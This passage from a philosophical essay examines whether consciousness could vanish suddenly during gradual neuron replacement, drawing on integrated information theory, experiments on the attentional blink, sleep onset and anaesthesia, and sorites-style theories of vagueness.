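Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and prominently defended by Christof Koch, offers a threshold that depends on structure. Its central quantity, Φ ("phi"), measures how much a system's causal influence on itself exceeds the influence of its parts taken separately. To calculate it, you choose a set of units, such as neurons, and compare the ways of cutting the set into parts that no longer affect one another. The system's integrated information is what it loses under the cut that makes the least difference, allowing for the sizes of the parts.

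According to Minds Online's *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, under the theory a system is conscious if and only if it has a higher value than any of its parts and any larger system that contains it. Theorists call this rule exclusion, and a system that satisfies it a complex.

*System Integrated Information* (2022) analyses some very small systems, including one of four symmetrically connected units with no weak links between parts. Cutting that system at its weakest point destroys 48.1 per cent of the information it specifies about its own causes and effects. The figure is 21.2 per cent for four units in two strongly connected pairs with weak links between them, and 10.0 per cent for a tight group of three with a fourth unit only loosely attached. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes a network of six units in three pairs, with weak connections between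 the pairs. Each pair is a complex, but the whole network is not.

Another example in *System Integrated Information* comes closer to a threshold. The strongest connections among five of its eight units form a ring. If the five are added in order, integrated information stays low for the first four, then rises substantially with the fifth, which closes the ring and leaves no weak point at which to divide it. Adding any of the three units outside the ring lowers it again, so the wiring explains where the border of the complex falls. But one unit in five is a large part of a system, and the calculation is far from feasible for anything the size of a brain.

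#### A smooth change with an abrupt result

An example with invented numbers shows how exclusion turns a smooth change into an abrupt one. Suppose a whole brain has a value of 100 when all the fibres between its hemispheres are intact, and this value falls in proportion to the number of fibres we cut. The left hemisphere by itself has a value of 40 and the right 38, and cutting the fibres changes neither.

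| Fibres intact | Whole brain | Left | Right | What is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 40 | 38 | The whole |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 38 | The whole |
| 41% | 41 | 40 | 38 | The whole |
| 39% | 39 | 40 | 38 | Each hemisphere separately |

Between the last two rows, the value for the whole brain falls only from 41 to 39, but that takes it below the left hemisphere's value. The whole brain is no longer a complex, so it has no experience. Each hemisphere now has its own experience, because the whole no longer excludes it.

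Tononi's theory makes this prediction about real brains. The encyclopaedia article *Integrated information theory* considers the corpus callosum, the bundle of roughly 200 million fibres that connects the two hemispheres. If the fibres gradually became less effective, at some point a minor change in the traffic between the hemispheres would split one experience into two. An early simulation in *An information integration theory of consciousness* shows the start and end of this process. Sixteen connected elements form one complex with a value of 72 bits, and cutting the links between the two halves leaves two complexes of eight elements, each with a lower value.

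Koch describes the reverse case in a conversation with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor (Mind Matters, 2025). He imagines connecting their two brains with more and more fibres. At first, Koch would see what Egnor sees, as if wearing an augmented-reality headset, but he would still be Koch. Once the number of fibres passed a certain threshold, both their minds would abruptly disappear and be replaced by a single new mind with four hemispheres, two mouths, four arms and four legs.

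#### Does rich experience give way to nothing?

At 41 per cent of the fibres, the whole brain has a rich experience, and at 39 per cent it has none. This is sudden disappearance in Chalmers's sense, at least for the whole brain. But the highest value anywhere in the head falls only from 41 to 40. If several quantities vary smoothly, the largest of them also varies smoothly, even though which one is largest can change abruptly. So long as each system's value changes smoothly, one system's rich experience can suddenly end only if another system begins to have experience that is about as rich. The theory then predicts sudden changes in which system is conscious, but no sudden loss of all consciousness in the head.

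If the surgeon reconnected the fibres, the changes in the table would happen in reverse, from the bottom row to the top. The right hemisphere's value would stay at 38, and nothing inside it would weaken. But it would stop having an experience of its own once the value for the whole exceeded the left hemisphere's. Whether a system is conscious can therefore depend on what it is connected to, even when its own value stays the same.

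The place where the change happens is not arbitrary, because it is where two values are equal, as with the free energies of water and ice. It is harder to justify what happens at that point. Physicists can explain why water settles into the state with less free energy from how its molecules move, but exclusion is a postulate. Its defenders argue that every experience has definite borders, and that treating overlapping systems as conscious would count the same causes more than once. This gives some support to choosing only one of the overlapping systems, but it doesn't explain why a margin of 1 in 40 should make the difference between a rich experience and none. Chalmers could reasonably say that the brute discontinuity remains in the exclusion postulate.

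Some critics reject Tononi's quantity itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, points out that a square grid of n simple logic gates has a value of about √n. A million gates would score around a thousand, while the same gates in a line would score very little. Tononi accepts that such a grid is conscious, which most people would take as a reason to doubt the theory. Sebastián, who helped to devise the bifurcation proposal, is also a critic. SCC-PhiLab lists him as a co-author of *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, a 2025 paper by a group that calls itself IIT-Concerned. But the argument about maxima does not depend on Tononi's choice of quantity. If experience belonged to whichever of several overlapping systems had the most of some other smoothly varying quantity, it could still pass abruptly from one system to another.

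### What the theory implies for silicon replacements

Integrated information theory does not require living cells for consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. At the level of neurons, this is close to Chalmers's principle. Robot's chips depend on one another just as Dave's neurons do, so if each chip counts as a single unit, Robot has the same integrated information as Dave.

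For Chalmers, it doesn't matter how a chip computes its output, but for Tononi and Koch the chip's internal wiring could determine whether Robot is conscious. According to *Integrated information theory*, the transistors in a digital computer cannot be grouped into larger units with the causal powers of neurons. The machine would break down into many tiny complexes, each existing for a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), even if its software simulated every neuron in a human brain. A neuromorphic computer, whose circuits physically work like neurons, could in principle be conscious. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, 2024) also denies that functional equivalence settles whether a computer is conscious.

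Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, adapts the replacement series so that it definitely uses the kind of hardware that Tononi and Koch consider unconscious. Tiny robots in the brain send each replaced neuron's inputs to an external computer, which calculates the output and sends it back. Once two connected neurons have both been replaced, the connection between them moves into the software as well. Shanahan takes Tononi and Koch to be committed to the view that consciousness would fade, because integrated information would gradually decrease until it was negligible.

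This seems right about the overall decline, but exclusion could also cause abrupt changes. At some point, the remaining brain tissue might have a higher value by itself than together with the computer. Experience would then contract abruptly to the tissue. If the surgery left two islands of tissue with only weak links between them, there might be two subjects instead of one. If the values changed smoothly, neither change would be a step from rich experience to no experience anywhere. But the values might jump, because removing a neuron is a discrete step, and the five-unit ring shows that one unit can matter a great deal. In a brain with billions of neurons and many alternative pathways, a single neuron would probably matter much less.

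If so, integrated information theory does not support the view that consciousness would vanish suddenly. Experience would shrink along with the tissue that supports it, while the person went on describing the basketball game in vivid detail. Chalmers's objection to fading then applies, and the theory's defenders have to accept that people can be badly wrong about their own experience.

Shanahan tries to show how hard this would be to accept in practice. He imagines converting Tononi into a digital simulation without telling him, torturing the simulation, and then restoring the original neurons. According to the theory, nobody felt any pain. Shanahan then supposes someone offers Tononi $10,000 to go through it again, with all memory of the torture erased before he is restored. If Tononi really believed the theory, he would think he had nothing to lose by accepting, but Shanahan thinks no one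 would agree, however poor or committed to the theory. He is probably right, but someone who was 95 per cent sure of the theory would still have a good reason to refuse, since $10,000 is not worth a one-in-twenty chance of being tortured. A refusal would show that Tononi was not certain of the theory, but the theory could still be true.

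## Do experiences in real brains start and stop abruptly?

Nobody has replaced a person's neurons with chips, but experiences start and stop in ordinary brains all the time. If they sometimes do so abruptly, a sudden end to experience during neuron replacement would seem less unnatural than Chalmers suggests. Researchers have looked for abrupt changes in people who are briefly shown words and pictures, falling asleep or undergoing anaesthesia.

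### Words that people see clearly or miss entirely

If you watch a rapid stream of items for two targets, you will often miss the second when it appears a few tenths of a second after the first. This lapse, called the attentional blink, is useful to researchers because the same display sometimes produces a conscious experience of the second target and sometimes doesn't.

In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) asked participants to rate the visibility of target words on a continuous scale. Participants used the scale in an all-or-none fashion during the attentional blink, a brief period after seeing one target when people often miss a second. They either identified a word as well as they did outside this period or did not detect it at all. Sergent and Dehaene suggest that neural activity reaches a bifurcation, where chance variation determines which of two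 states it enters.

Sergent, Dehaene and Sylvain Baillet then recorded the brain's electrical activity during the blink, and Dehaene (2026) summarizes the results in a lecture. About 96 and 180 milliseconds after the word appeared, responses at the back of the head were the same whether or not people saw it. Responses to seen and unseen words diverged suddenly at around 270 milliseconds, and the difference became all-or-none in later waves, at about 436 and 576 milliseconds. Schwitzgebel cites the same experiment for nearly the opposite purpose, as one of several in which responses or brain activity sometimes fell between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns.

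Someone who misses a word during the attentional blink is still conscious. She sees the rest of the stream and feels the chair she is sitting on. The blink might show that parts of an experience can switch on and off, but it is not an example of rich experience disappearing altogether.

The pattern also varies between experiments. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists the conflicting results. People gave few medium ratings in Sergent and Dehaene's blink experiment and in a task with numbers that were masked (made hard to see by other images shown close in time). But they gave medium ratings to masked words, which Sergent and Dehaene also tested, and to masked shapes, faint gratings and moving dots. A follow-up study of words in the attentional blink also found medium ratings, so the original result may depend on details of the procedure.

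### Does the blink remove a target or weaken it?

Besides ratings, there is evidence from another version of the task, in which people watch a series of coloured circles with two squares among them and then report the colour of each square. Researchers measure how far each answer is from the true colour. If the blink removes some squares from experience and leaves the others intact, people should guess more often, but their other answers should be as precise as before. If it weakens the experience of every square, the answers should become less precise.

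The results in *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* fit the first prediction. Changing the delay between the targets changed how likely people were to see the second one, but not how precisely they represented it. The researchers concluded that awareness is all-or-none.

*Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound* raises a statistical objection to this conclusion. A very weak signal produces answers scattered so widely that the standard analysis counts many of them as guesses, which puts a ceiling on the measured imprecision of the remaining answers. In the colour experiment, imprecision was already close to that ceiling at the longest delays, where the first target should hardly interfere with the second. Weakening the signal further could then show up only as more guesses, even if nothing had switched off.

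This objection is serious because a gradual loss could have produced the pattern that seemed to rule one out, though it doesn't show that the loss was gradual. Other experiments have found both gradual and discrete changes. According to *Two faces of perceptual awareness during the attentional blink*, awareness was gradual when the first target made people spread their attention over more than one location. Their impressions of the second target were then poor but still approached its actual identity. When attention covered a single location, the evidence favoured a discrete change.

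### Faint glimpses of a scene

Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, found more evidence of gradual change. They showed people a photograph for a tenth of a second with a ring of six letters on top. Participants first said whether the ring contained an X or an N, which was easy when the other letters were all Os and harder when they varied. They then said whether the scene was indoors or outdoors and rated how clearly they had seen it, choosing from "not at all clearly", "brief glimpse", "fairly clearly" and "absolutely clearly".

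The first experiment used photographs at eight levels of contrast, from 3 to 24 per cent. Kumar and Srinivasan fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's average clarity ratings and analysed the 25 people (out of 33) whom it fitted well. The steepness they report implies that ratings typically rose from 10 to 90 per cent of the way up the curve over about 8 percentage points of contrast with the easy letter task, and about 13 with the hard one. In a second experiment with 37 people, the researchers added visual noise instead of lowering the contrast, and the hard task nearly doubled the range of noise over which ratings changed.

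A smooth curve of average ratings doesn't prove that anyone had a faint experience. If people saw every photograph either perfectly or not at all, their average rating would still rise smoothly as the share of perfect views increased. The individual ratings are better evidence. People often chose "brief glimpse", and at most of the middle and higher contrasts they chose it more often when the letter task was hard. So distraction seems to have produced more intermediate ratings, not just more failures to see.

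But a participant who reports a "brief glimpse" might have had a dim experience of the scene, or she might have been fully aware of only a few details. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* argues that current methods cannot distinguish graded awareness from all-or-none awareness of graded contents. In both cases she has some experience, so these ratings are not evidence of borderline consciousness. They also don't make Joe's condition more believable, because participants who glimpse a scene faintly say that they only glimpsed it, while Joe would call his faint colours vivid.

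### How a network of neurons could switch

Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues used a computer model of 40 areas of the macaque cortex to show how one stimulus could have two very different outcomes (*A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, 2025). They linked the areas according to connections measured in real monkeys. On each trial, they gave the primary visual area a weak input for 50 milliseconds.

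Activity in the visual area rose roughly in proportion to the input and then died away. In a network of frontal and parietal areas, activity either climbed to about 40 spikes per second after about 200 milliseconds, or fell back to about 5 or fewer. The researchers counted the high rate as detecting the stimulus. Stronger inputs produced the high rate more often, but no trial settled between the two rates. Random noise could make two trials with identical inputs end differently.

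The researchers explain this with a simplified model of a single area. Without input, the area's excitation can settle near 0 or near 0.5, with a tipping point at about 0.2. Input temporarily removes the lower resting level, so excitation starts to climb. If it has passed the tipping point when the input stops, it keeps rising. Otherwise, it falls back. This is the general kind of switch that Sebastián and Martínez had in mind, but it involves a variable that neuroscientists know how to measure.

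The simulation supports the claim that a cortex could switch abruptly more strongly than the claim that ours does. Klatzmann and colleagues adjusted the model so that one prefrontal area had two stable states, although the connections between areas then produced similar behaviour in about 17 areas. They also used the model to predict how the proportions of two receptor types vary across the cortex, and data from macaque brains matched the prediction. The match supports the model's account of the wiring, but we can't learn from it what a monkey experiences.

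Even in the model, firing rates take a fraction of a second to pass through the levels between 5 and 40. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about physical changes in general. A beam that snaps, for example, is briefly partway through snapping. If experience can never be indeterminate, even for a millisecond, then it must begin more abruptly than any ordinary change in the brain, unless it depends on a quantum jump.

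#### Access and experience

Klatzmann and colleagues present their simulation as a model of conscious access, the process that lets a stimulus into the stream of consciousness and makes it reportable. They build on Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory, in which access happens when the brain broadcasts information about the stimulus to many of its areas. But experience may not begin when access does. In the simulation, activity in the visual areas is very similar whether the stimulus is detected or missed, and it grows smoothly with the strength of the stimulus. If experience depended on that activity, it would vary smoothly too, and only the ability to report it would switch on suddenly.

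Experiments without reports help only a little. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021), Sergent and her colleagues describe a similar split in the brain's responses to sounds, which is useful because most earlier tests had used images whose abrupt onsets might have caused the abrupt responses. The split also occurred when listeners did not have to report the sounds, so it can't just reflect preparation for an answer. But a sound can be available for report even if nobody asks about it, so the experiment leaves open whether the split reflects a change in access, in experience or in both.

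### Falling asleep

Falling asleep is a closer comparison with the replacement series, because it may end experience altogether. In *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025) analysed EEG recordings of 1,011 people with an average age of 69. For every six-second stretch, they calculated 50 features of the signal, such as the strength of its slow waves. They treated these features as the coordinates of the brain's state in a 50-dimensional space, and measured its distance from the person's typical position in the first ten minutes of sleep.

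On average, this distance stayed fairly stable until about ten minutes before sleep and then dropped steeply in the last few minutes. A standard bifurcation curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the averaged data. The curve fitted individuals less closely. It accounted for an average of 69 per cent of the variation among the 603 people whose data the researchers could fit individually and who then stayed properly asleep. In a second group of 36 younger people, recorded over several nights, the figure was 78 per cent.

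The distance also began to fluctuate more, and more slowly, in the minutes before it dropped. Bifurcation theory predicts this because a system near a tipping point recovers slowly from small disturbances. This is good evidence that falling asleep involves more than a steady decline. But Li and colleagues did not compare the bifurcation with rival models, and they accept that another kind of system might also fit the data. Most features did not show the pattern consistently on their own.

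The change at the tipping point is also unlikely to be a loss of consciousness. The average tipping point came about two minutes before the first full minute of a stage called N2, which the researchers counted as the start of sleep. By the usual criteria, 71 per cent of the people in the larger group were still awake at the tipping point. Experience also often continues after sleep begins, so someone who is dreaming is still conscious despite having passed the tipping point. Schwitzgebel notes that people report dreams from other stages of sleep as well as from rapid-eye-movement sleep.

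Different parts of the brain also tipped at different times. In people for whom the researchers could compare the two regions, the back of the brain reached its tipping point an average of 2.25 minutes before sleep began, and the front 1.35 minutes before. For almost a minute, the back of a typical person's brain had started its rapid descent into sleep while the front had not. If consciousness depended on this change, it would be hard to say which region's tipping point mattered.

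### Anaesthesia

Anaesthesia resembles the replacement series in that doctors can deepen it in small steps. Schwitzgebel concludes from studies published between 2005 and 2019 that people can apparently sometimes be conscious under general anaesthesia, and that various intermediate states lie between general anaesthesia and ordinary wakefulness. He also concludes that the brain contains separate networks that do not all change at the same moment, although rapid transitions are also common.

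These findings count against the idea that an anaesthetic works like a light switch, but they don't establish that anyone under anaesthesia is a borderline case of consciousness. A lightly anaesthetized patient's brain may be halfway between two familiar patterns while the patient is definitely having a confused experience, or definitely having none. We could infer an indeterminate experience from an intermediate brain state only if we knew how experience depends on the brain, which is the point in dispute.

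### A dilemma for perfectly sharp transitions

Schwitzgebel uses this evidence against what he calls the Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View. On this view, whatever consciousness depends on may come in degrees, but consciousness always begins with a large, sudden change and never has borderline cases. Schwitzgebel thinks borderline cases exist, but the dilemma he poses here is a problem for the sharp view even if he is wrong about that.

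When water freezes, many of its properties change at about the same time. For example, you can now cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. If consciousness is like this, its arrival should bring equally sudden changes in memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity. This may sometimes happen, as in the experiments that found all-or-none perception. But the evidence from sleep and anaesthesia does not suggest that many properties always change together at the border of consciousness. Schwitzgebel adds that nothing in a child's development looks like a sudden start of consciousness, since even birth takes time. Across the animal kingdom, abilities form an approximate continuum, with no obvious gap between conscious and unconscious species.

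A defender can reply that consciousness changes sharply even when nothing else does. Schwitzgebel objects that this separates consciousness from the processes that were supposed to explain it, because a slight increase in information sharing, for instance, would be enough to produce it. He thinks the reply also separates consciousness from our evidence for it, which is what people say and do and what their brains are doing at the time, and makes consciousness seem unimportant to how we think and act.

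The dilemma is a good objection to the claim that the border of consciousness is sharp everywhere, but a much weaker one to the claim that it is sharp somewhere. Schwitzgebel says his argument is compatible with sudden transitions being typical and important. Someone could also avoid the dilemma by saying that the change at the border is sharp but tiny, like the last grey dot disappearing from a shrinking visual field. This doesn't help a defender of sudden disappearance, who needs a large change.

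### When everything else stays the same

In all these cases, brain activity changes along with experience, whereas functional organization stays fixed along the replacement series. Because of this difference, the experiments provide some examples of abrupt changes in experience but support neither sudden disappearance nor fading during neuron replacement.

A defender of sudden disappearance supposes that experience vanishes while functioning stays the same, so he has already accepted the half of Schwitzgebel's dilemma in which nothing else changes. But he may not have to accept that experience is idle in people like Dave. If he thinks that experience is a kind of activity in living neurons, this doesn't follow from the replacement series. Dave's headache is then part of what makes him complain, because the neurons that realize it drive his speech. Chips do that job in Robot, but the headache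 still does something in Dave, just as a brass key does something when it opens a lock that a steel key could also open.

A harder problem to avoid is that the replacement series separates experience from the evidence for it. Scientists identify the brain activity that goes with experience by comparing trials on which people say they saw something with trials on which they say they didn't. That method doesn't work along the replacement series, because the reports never differ. A scientist could learn everything about the attentional blink, sleep and anaesthesia in ordinary brains and still not know where in the series experience ended, because none of those cases separates living neurons from functional organization.

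Schwitzgebel considers one more objection, that consciousness could have a perfectly sharp border without anything dramatic happening there. Consciousness could be exactly one in a series of properties, each requiring slightly more of whatever consciousness depends on. He replies that if crossing the border makes no important difference, we have no reason to care about that property more than about its neighbours in the series. Some philosophers also expect any vague word, including "bald", to have this kind of border.

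## Is the replacement argument a sorites argument?

An ancient puzzle about heaps leads some philosophers to think that even "bald" has an exact border. A million grains of wheat make a heap. If you take one grain away from a heap, you still have a heap. So 999,999 grains make a heap, and if you repeat the step often enough, you have to conclude that a single grain does too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle probably goes back to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and takes its name from *soros*, Greek for "heap".

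An argument of the same form fits the replacement series:

1. System 1, who is Dave, is conscious.
2. If a system in the series is conscious, so is the next one.
3. So Robot is conscious.

If this were Chalmers's argument, it would be no better than the argument about the heap. Some writers do present it this way. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which argues that only living things can be conscious, describes it as an induction: replacing one neuron is a negligible change, so consciousness stays the same, and we can repeat the step until no neurons are left. The paper replies that each replacement severs part of the person's experience, which fades until only "a speaking automaton" remains. This adequately answers the induction, but it accepts the fading that Chalmers argues against. The paper also says that a subject's report of no change after full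 replacement would be evidence against its view, but a functional isomorph of Dave would report no change regardless of what it experienced.

### The step that Chalmers says he does not take

Chalmers denies that he is offering a sorites argument. He says such arguments get their force by ignoring a continuum between two apparent opposites, such as heaps and non-heaps. He allows that there might be a continuum between Dave and Robot, but rejects the intermediate cases because Joe would be massively wrong about his own experience. Mogensen points out that if experience could fade almost to nothing, replacing one more neuron could presumably end it. Since Chalmers grants this possibility for the sake of argument, he can't be assuming that replacing one neuron always leaves a conscious system conscious.

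This reply succeeds for fading, because the complaint about Joe doesn't depend on small steps. It would be just as strong if the series contained only Dave, Joe and Robot.

Small steps do matter to Chalmers's case against sudden disappearance, which needs the premise that a system with rich experience is never followed by a system with none. This premise is weaker than the step in the sorites. Removing one grain never turns a metre-high pile into a bare floor, but no paradox follows, because the pile can shrink gradually. Likewise, Chalmers's premise implies that the system after Dave has some experience, but not that it has rich enough experience for the premise to apply again.

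Chalmers also argues against fading. If experience cannot fade, every conscious system in the series has rich experience. If rich experience cannot suddenly disappear, the next system has some experience too. His premises therefore commit him to the sorites step, that if one system is conscious, so is the next, even though he doesn't assume it.

An argument can have the same form as a sorites argument without being faulty. If each falling domino knocks over the next, the last domino in the row will fall, and nobody calls this a fallacy. The heap argument is a paradox because we already know that one grain is not a heap, whereas whether Robot is conscious is the question at issue. The strength of a step-by-step argument depends on our reasons for believing the step. We believe it about dominoes because we know how one knocks over another. Chalmers supports the step in the replacement argument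 with claims about self-knowledge and the continuity of natural laws, which have nothing to do with heaps.

Chalmers's other reasons are closer to the ones that make the heap puzzle work. He asks why experience should end at 50 per cent neural and not 25, just as we can ask why a heap should need 10,000 grains and not 9,999. He points out that we could divide a replacement into still smaller steps, but we could also divide the grains. Mogensen notes that Chalmers, elsewhere in his book, finds it odd that a system with n elements could not be conscious but one with n + 1 could, which is very nearly the sorites step. So Chalmers is right that his argument isn't a sorites, but part of his case against sudden disappearance appeals to the intuition that makes sorites arguments tempting.

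### Why classical logic requires a cut-off

Suppose that Dave is conscious, Robot is not, and every system in between either is conscious or isn't. Then the series from Dave to Robot must contain a first system that isn't conscious. That system can't be Dave, so another comes just before it. The earlier system must be conscious, since it precedes the first one that isn't, so there is a cut-off between the two.

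The proof uses no facts about brains, so it works equally well for a row of piles from a heap down to a single grain, or a row of men, each with slightly less hair than the last. It also doesn't settle how much the last conscious system experiences. That system could be watching the whole basketball game, or it could have only a tiny grey dot left in its visual field.

Anyone who accepts classical logic and thinks that Robot is unconscious must therefore accept a cut-off, even if they think experience fades. Chalmers can reasonably object to a large drop at the cut-off, but not to the cut-off itself. But the same proof implies that if we remove grains from a heap one at a time, there is a last heap, which most people find hard to believe. Theories of vagueness differ in how they treat this result.

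### A cut-off that nobody can find

Epistemicists accept the proof. Timothy Williamson, the best-known of them, argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that removing one particular grain turns a heap into a non-heap, although we can never know which grain. On this view, "if a pile is a heap, so is the pile with one grain fewer" is false in one case. In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (1995), Wright calls the view "bizarre-seeming" but grants that it is the simplest possible solution to the paradox and leaves classical logic untouched.

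Williamson thinks that the border of a vague word depends on how people are disposed to use it. We cannot survey all those dispositions, and we don't know the rule by which they determine a border. He also explains why looking more closely at the pile wouldn't help. If you call the smallest heap a heap, you are right, but you would probably have said the same, wrongly, about the pile with one grain fewer. You are therefore right by luck and don't know that it is a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry objects that this adds mysteries, because we have to believe in an unknowable border fixed by an unknowable function of unknowable patterns of use.

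The replacement series creates a further difficulty for this account. As a pile shrinks, people begin to hesitate over calling it a heap, so their usage plausibly sets the border somewhere around there. But every system in the replacement series looks and sounds just like Dave, so people who went by behaviour would call them all conscious. They would hesitate only if they knew about the chips, and they disagree about whether chips matter. If "conscious" has a border near the middle of the series, it is hard to see how usage could have set it there.

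Not all epistemicists believe in a single border. Jeffrey Watson, in *Vagueness: Two Myths* (2026), argues that if meaning depends on use, we should expect a vague word to apply patchily in its grey zone. A man with a certain number of hairs might be bald, a man with one fewer not bald, and a man with two fewer bald again. A finite row of men would then contain several neighbouring pairs in which one man is bald and the other isn't. This is tolerable for baldness, but it would be very odd if Dave's experience stopped, returned and stopped again as the surgeon worked steadily through his brain.

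Watson's explanation of why the sorites step seems true is more useful here. He thinks our intuitions support only a generalization that allows exceptions, like "dogs bark", which is true even though some dogs don't. "Replacing one neuron does not end experience" could be true in the same way even if one of a hundred billion replacements did end it. Our confidence in the generalization would then not be evidence against a cut-off.

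### A cut-off in no particular place

Supervaluationists deny that "heap" has one exact border. The classic statement of their theory is *Vagueness, truth and logic* (Fine, 1975). They hold that the meaning of a vague word allows several ways of making it precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

Suppose we simplify the replacement series to 100 systems, with Dave as system 1 and Robot as system 100. Suppose also that "conscious" is vague, which some philosophers deny, and that there are 20 acceptable ways of making it precise. On the first, the last conscious system is system 40, on the second it is system 41, and so on up to system 59.

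Systems 1 to 40 are conscious on all 20 ways, so it is true that they are conscious. Systems 60 to 100 are conscious on none, so it is false that they are. The 19 systems in between are borderline cases. System 50, for example, is conscious on the ten ways that put the last conscious system between 50 and 59 but not on the other ten, so "System 50 is conscious" is neither true nor false.

The sentence "There is a cut-off" is true, because each of the 20 ways puts a cut-off somewhere. But it is not true of any particular pair of systems that the cut-off falls between them. "System 50 is conscious and system 51 is not", for example, is true on only one way, the one that makes system 50 the last conscious system. The same goes for each of the other possible places, from 40 and 41 to 59 and 60.

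Something similar happens when a committee has resolved to hire one of 20 candidates but has not yet chosen. It is settled that one of them will get the job, but not which one. The comparison is imperfect because the committee will eventually choose, whereas the meaning of "heap" may never be settled. We normally expect a claim that something exists to be true because of some particular thing, and supervaluationists have to give this up. They reply that a truly sharp border would need a particular pair of neighbours, which their theory does not supply.

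The theory also explains what is wrong with the sorites step. In a handout on Fine's theory, Kennedy gives the example of a row of stones, each a gram lighter than the one before. However you make "heavy" precise, one of the stones will be heavy and the next will not. So the claim that a stone one gram lighter than a heavy stone is always heavy is false on every precise meaning of the word, even though nobody can identify the stone where it fails.

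Whether this leaves room for consciousness to disappear suddenly depends on what Chalmers means to rule out. If he denies that there is any step at which rich experience ends, he denies something that the supervaluationist thinks could be true. If he denies only that some particular step ends it, the supervaluationist can agree with him and still think that Robot is unconscious. Mogensen uses this distinction in his reply to Chalmers.

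The example is unrealistic because it gives the clear cases exact borders. System 40 is conscious on all 20 ways of making the word precise and system 41 is not conscious on all of them, so the clearly conscious systems end at exactly 40. The clearly non-conscious ones begin at exactly 60. Anyone who doubts that "heap" has one exact border has as much reason to doubt that it has two. Supervaluationists usually answer that it is also vague which ways of making a word precise are acceptable, so the borders of the clear cases are vague too. Critics doubt whether the theory's account of truth still works if this is so.

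### Sentences that are partly true

Another response is that truth comes in degrees, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). A *primer on vagueness* written for a logicians' mailing list gives the example "Harry is bald", which might be true to degree 0.87. One way to assign degrees is to count the share of acceptable ways of making a vague word precise that make the sentence true. "System 45 is conscious" is then true to degree 0.75, "System 50 is conscious" to degree 0.5 and "System 55 is conscious" to degree 0.25. These numbers measure how true the sentences are, not how vivid anyone's experience is.

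The count helps explain why the sorites is so persuasive. "If system 50 is conscious, so is system 51" fails on only one of the 20 ways of drawing the line, so it is 95 per cent true, and every other step in the series is at least as true. But each way of drawing the line makes a different step fail, so the claim that every step holds is true on none of them. The error in each step is easy to overlook because it is small, but together the errors lead from a truth to a falsehood.

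Fuzzy logic calculates degrees differently. In a standard version, "A and B" is as true as the less true of its parts, and "not A" has a degree of 1 minus the degree of A. A conditional loses only as much truth as there is between its "if" part and its "then" part. A claim about every step is as true as its least true case, and a claim that there is a cut-off is as true as its most true case. If we start from the same degrees for the individual systems, the two methods compare as follows:

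| Sentence | Share of the 20 ways | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|
| System 50 is conscious | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| If system 50 is conscious, so is system 51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| System 50 is conscious and system 51 is not | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| There is a cut-off somewhere | 1 | 0.5 |
| At every step, if a system is conscious, so is the next | 0 | 0.95 |

In fuzzy logic, it is not simply true that there is a cut-off, but some compound sentences get implausible truth values. A contributor to AskPhilosophers objects that fuzzy logic makes "N grains can make a heap and N + 1 grains can't" about half true for some N, when the sentence is clearly false. Williamson (2016) makes a similar objection using two heaps that match grain for grain. If you keep removing corresponding grains from both, "there is a heap on the left" and "there is a heap on the right" will eventually both be half true. Then "there is a heap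 on the left and no heap on the right" is half true as well, which is absurd because the piles are exactly alike.

The same happens with two exact copies of system 50 sitting side by side at the game. Fuzzy logic makes it half true that one is conscious and the other isn't. Counting the acceptable ways of making "conscious" precise correctly gives this claim a degree of truth of zero, because each of those ways must treat exact copies alike. This is a good reason to prefer counting, but anyone who does must agree with the supervaluationist that it is completely true that there is a cut-off.

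### Is the charge of arbitrariness special to consciousness?

Chalmers says that any particular point for experience to disappear would be arbitrary. If the epistemicist is right, heaps end at an exact number of grains, and any number you propose will look just as arbitrary. If the supervaluationist is right, there is still a last heap, although each place we could put it is arbitrary. Either way, a cut-off can look arbitrary at every possible point without being impossible. In a 2010 blog post, *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self*, Schwitzgebel remarks that it seems bizarre for consciousness to disappear between 50,000,000,001 neurons and 50,000,000,000. It does seem bizarre, but it also seems bizarre for 10,000 grains to be a heap and 9,999 not to be.

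Even so, someone who can accept a hidden last heap may be unable to accept a hidden last experience, probably because the border of "heap" seems to depend on us. If English speakers used the word slightly more strictly, the border would fall at a different grain, but the piles of wheat would be the same. Some epistemicists go further. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Sorites Paradox* describes a view, due to Delia Graff Fara, on which the border moves with the speaker's interests. But a change in how people use the word "conscious", or in someone's interests, would not end a headache felt by Dave's counterpart in the middle of the series.

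The two cases also differ in what seems left to find out. Few people mind that no inquiry could identify the smallest heap, because once you know the number and arrangement of the grains, you know everything about the pile that could matter. A patient halfway through the replacements would want to know whether he will feel anything after the next one. If the surgeon answered that it depends on how you make a word precise, he would think she had misunderstood the question.

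Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, asks whether the things it is rational to want, or to want to avoid, for their own sake are all precise. If they are, and if it is rational to care about having experience for its own sake, then experience cannot be vague in the way that heaps are. But the patient's concern is weak evidence for this, because people can want a definite answer where there isn't one. People also value friendship for its own sake, and it can surely be unclear whether two people are still friends.

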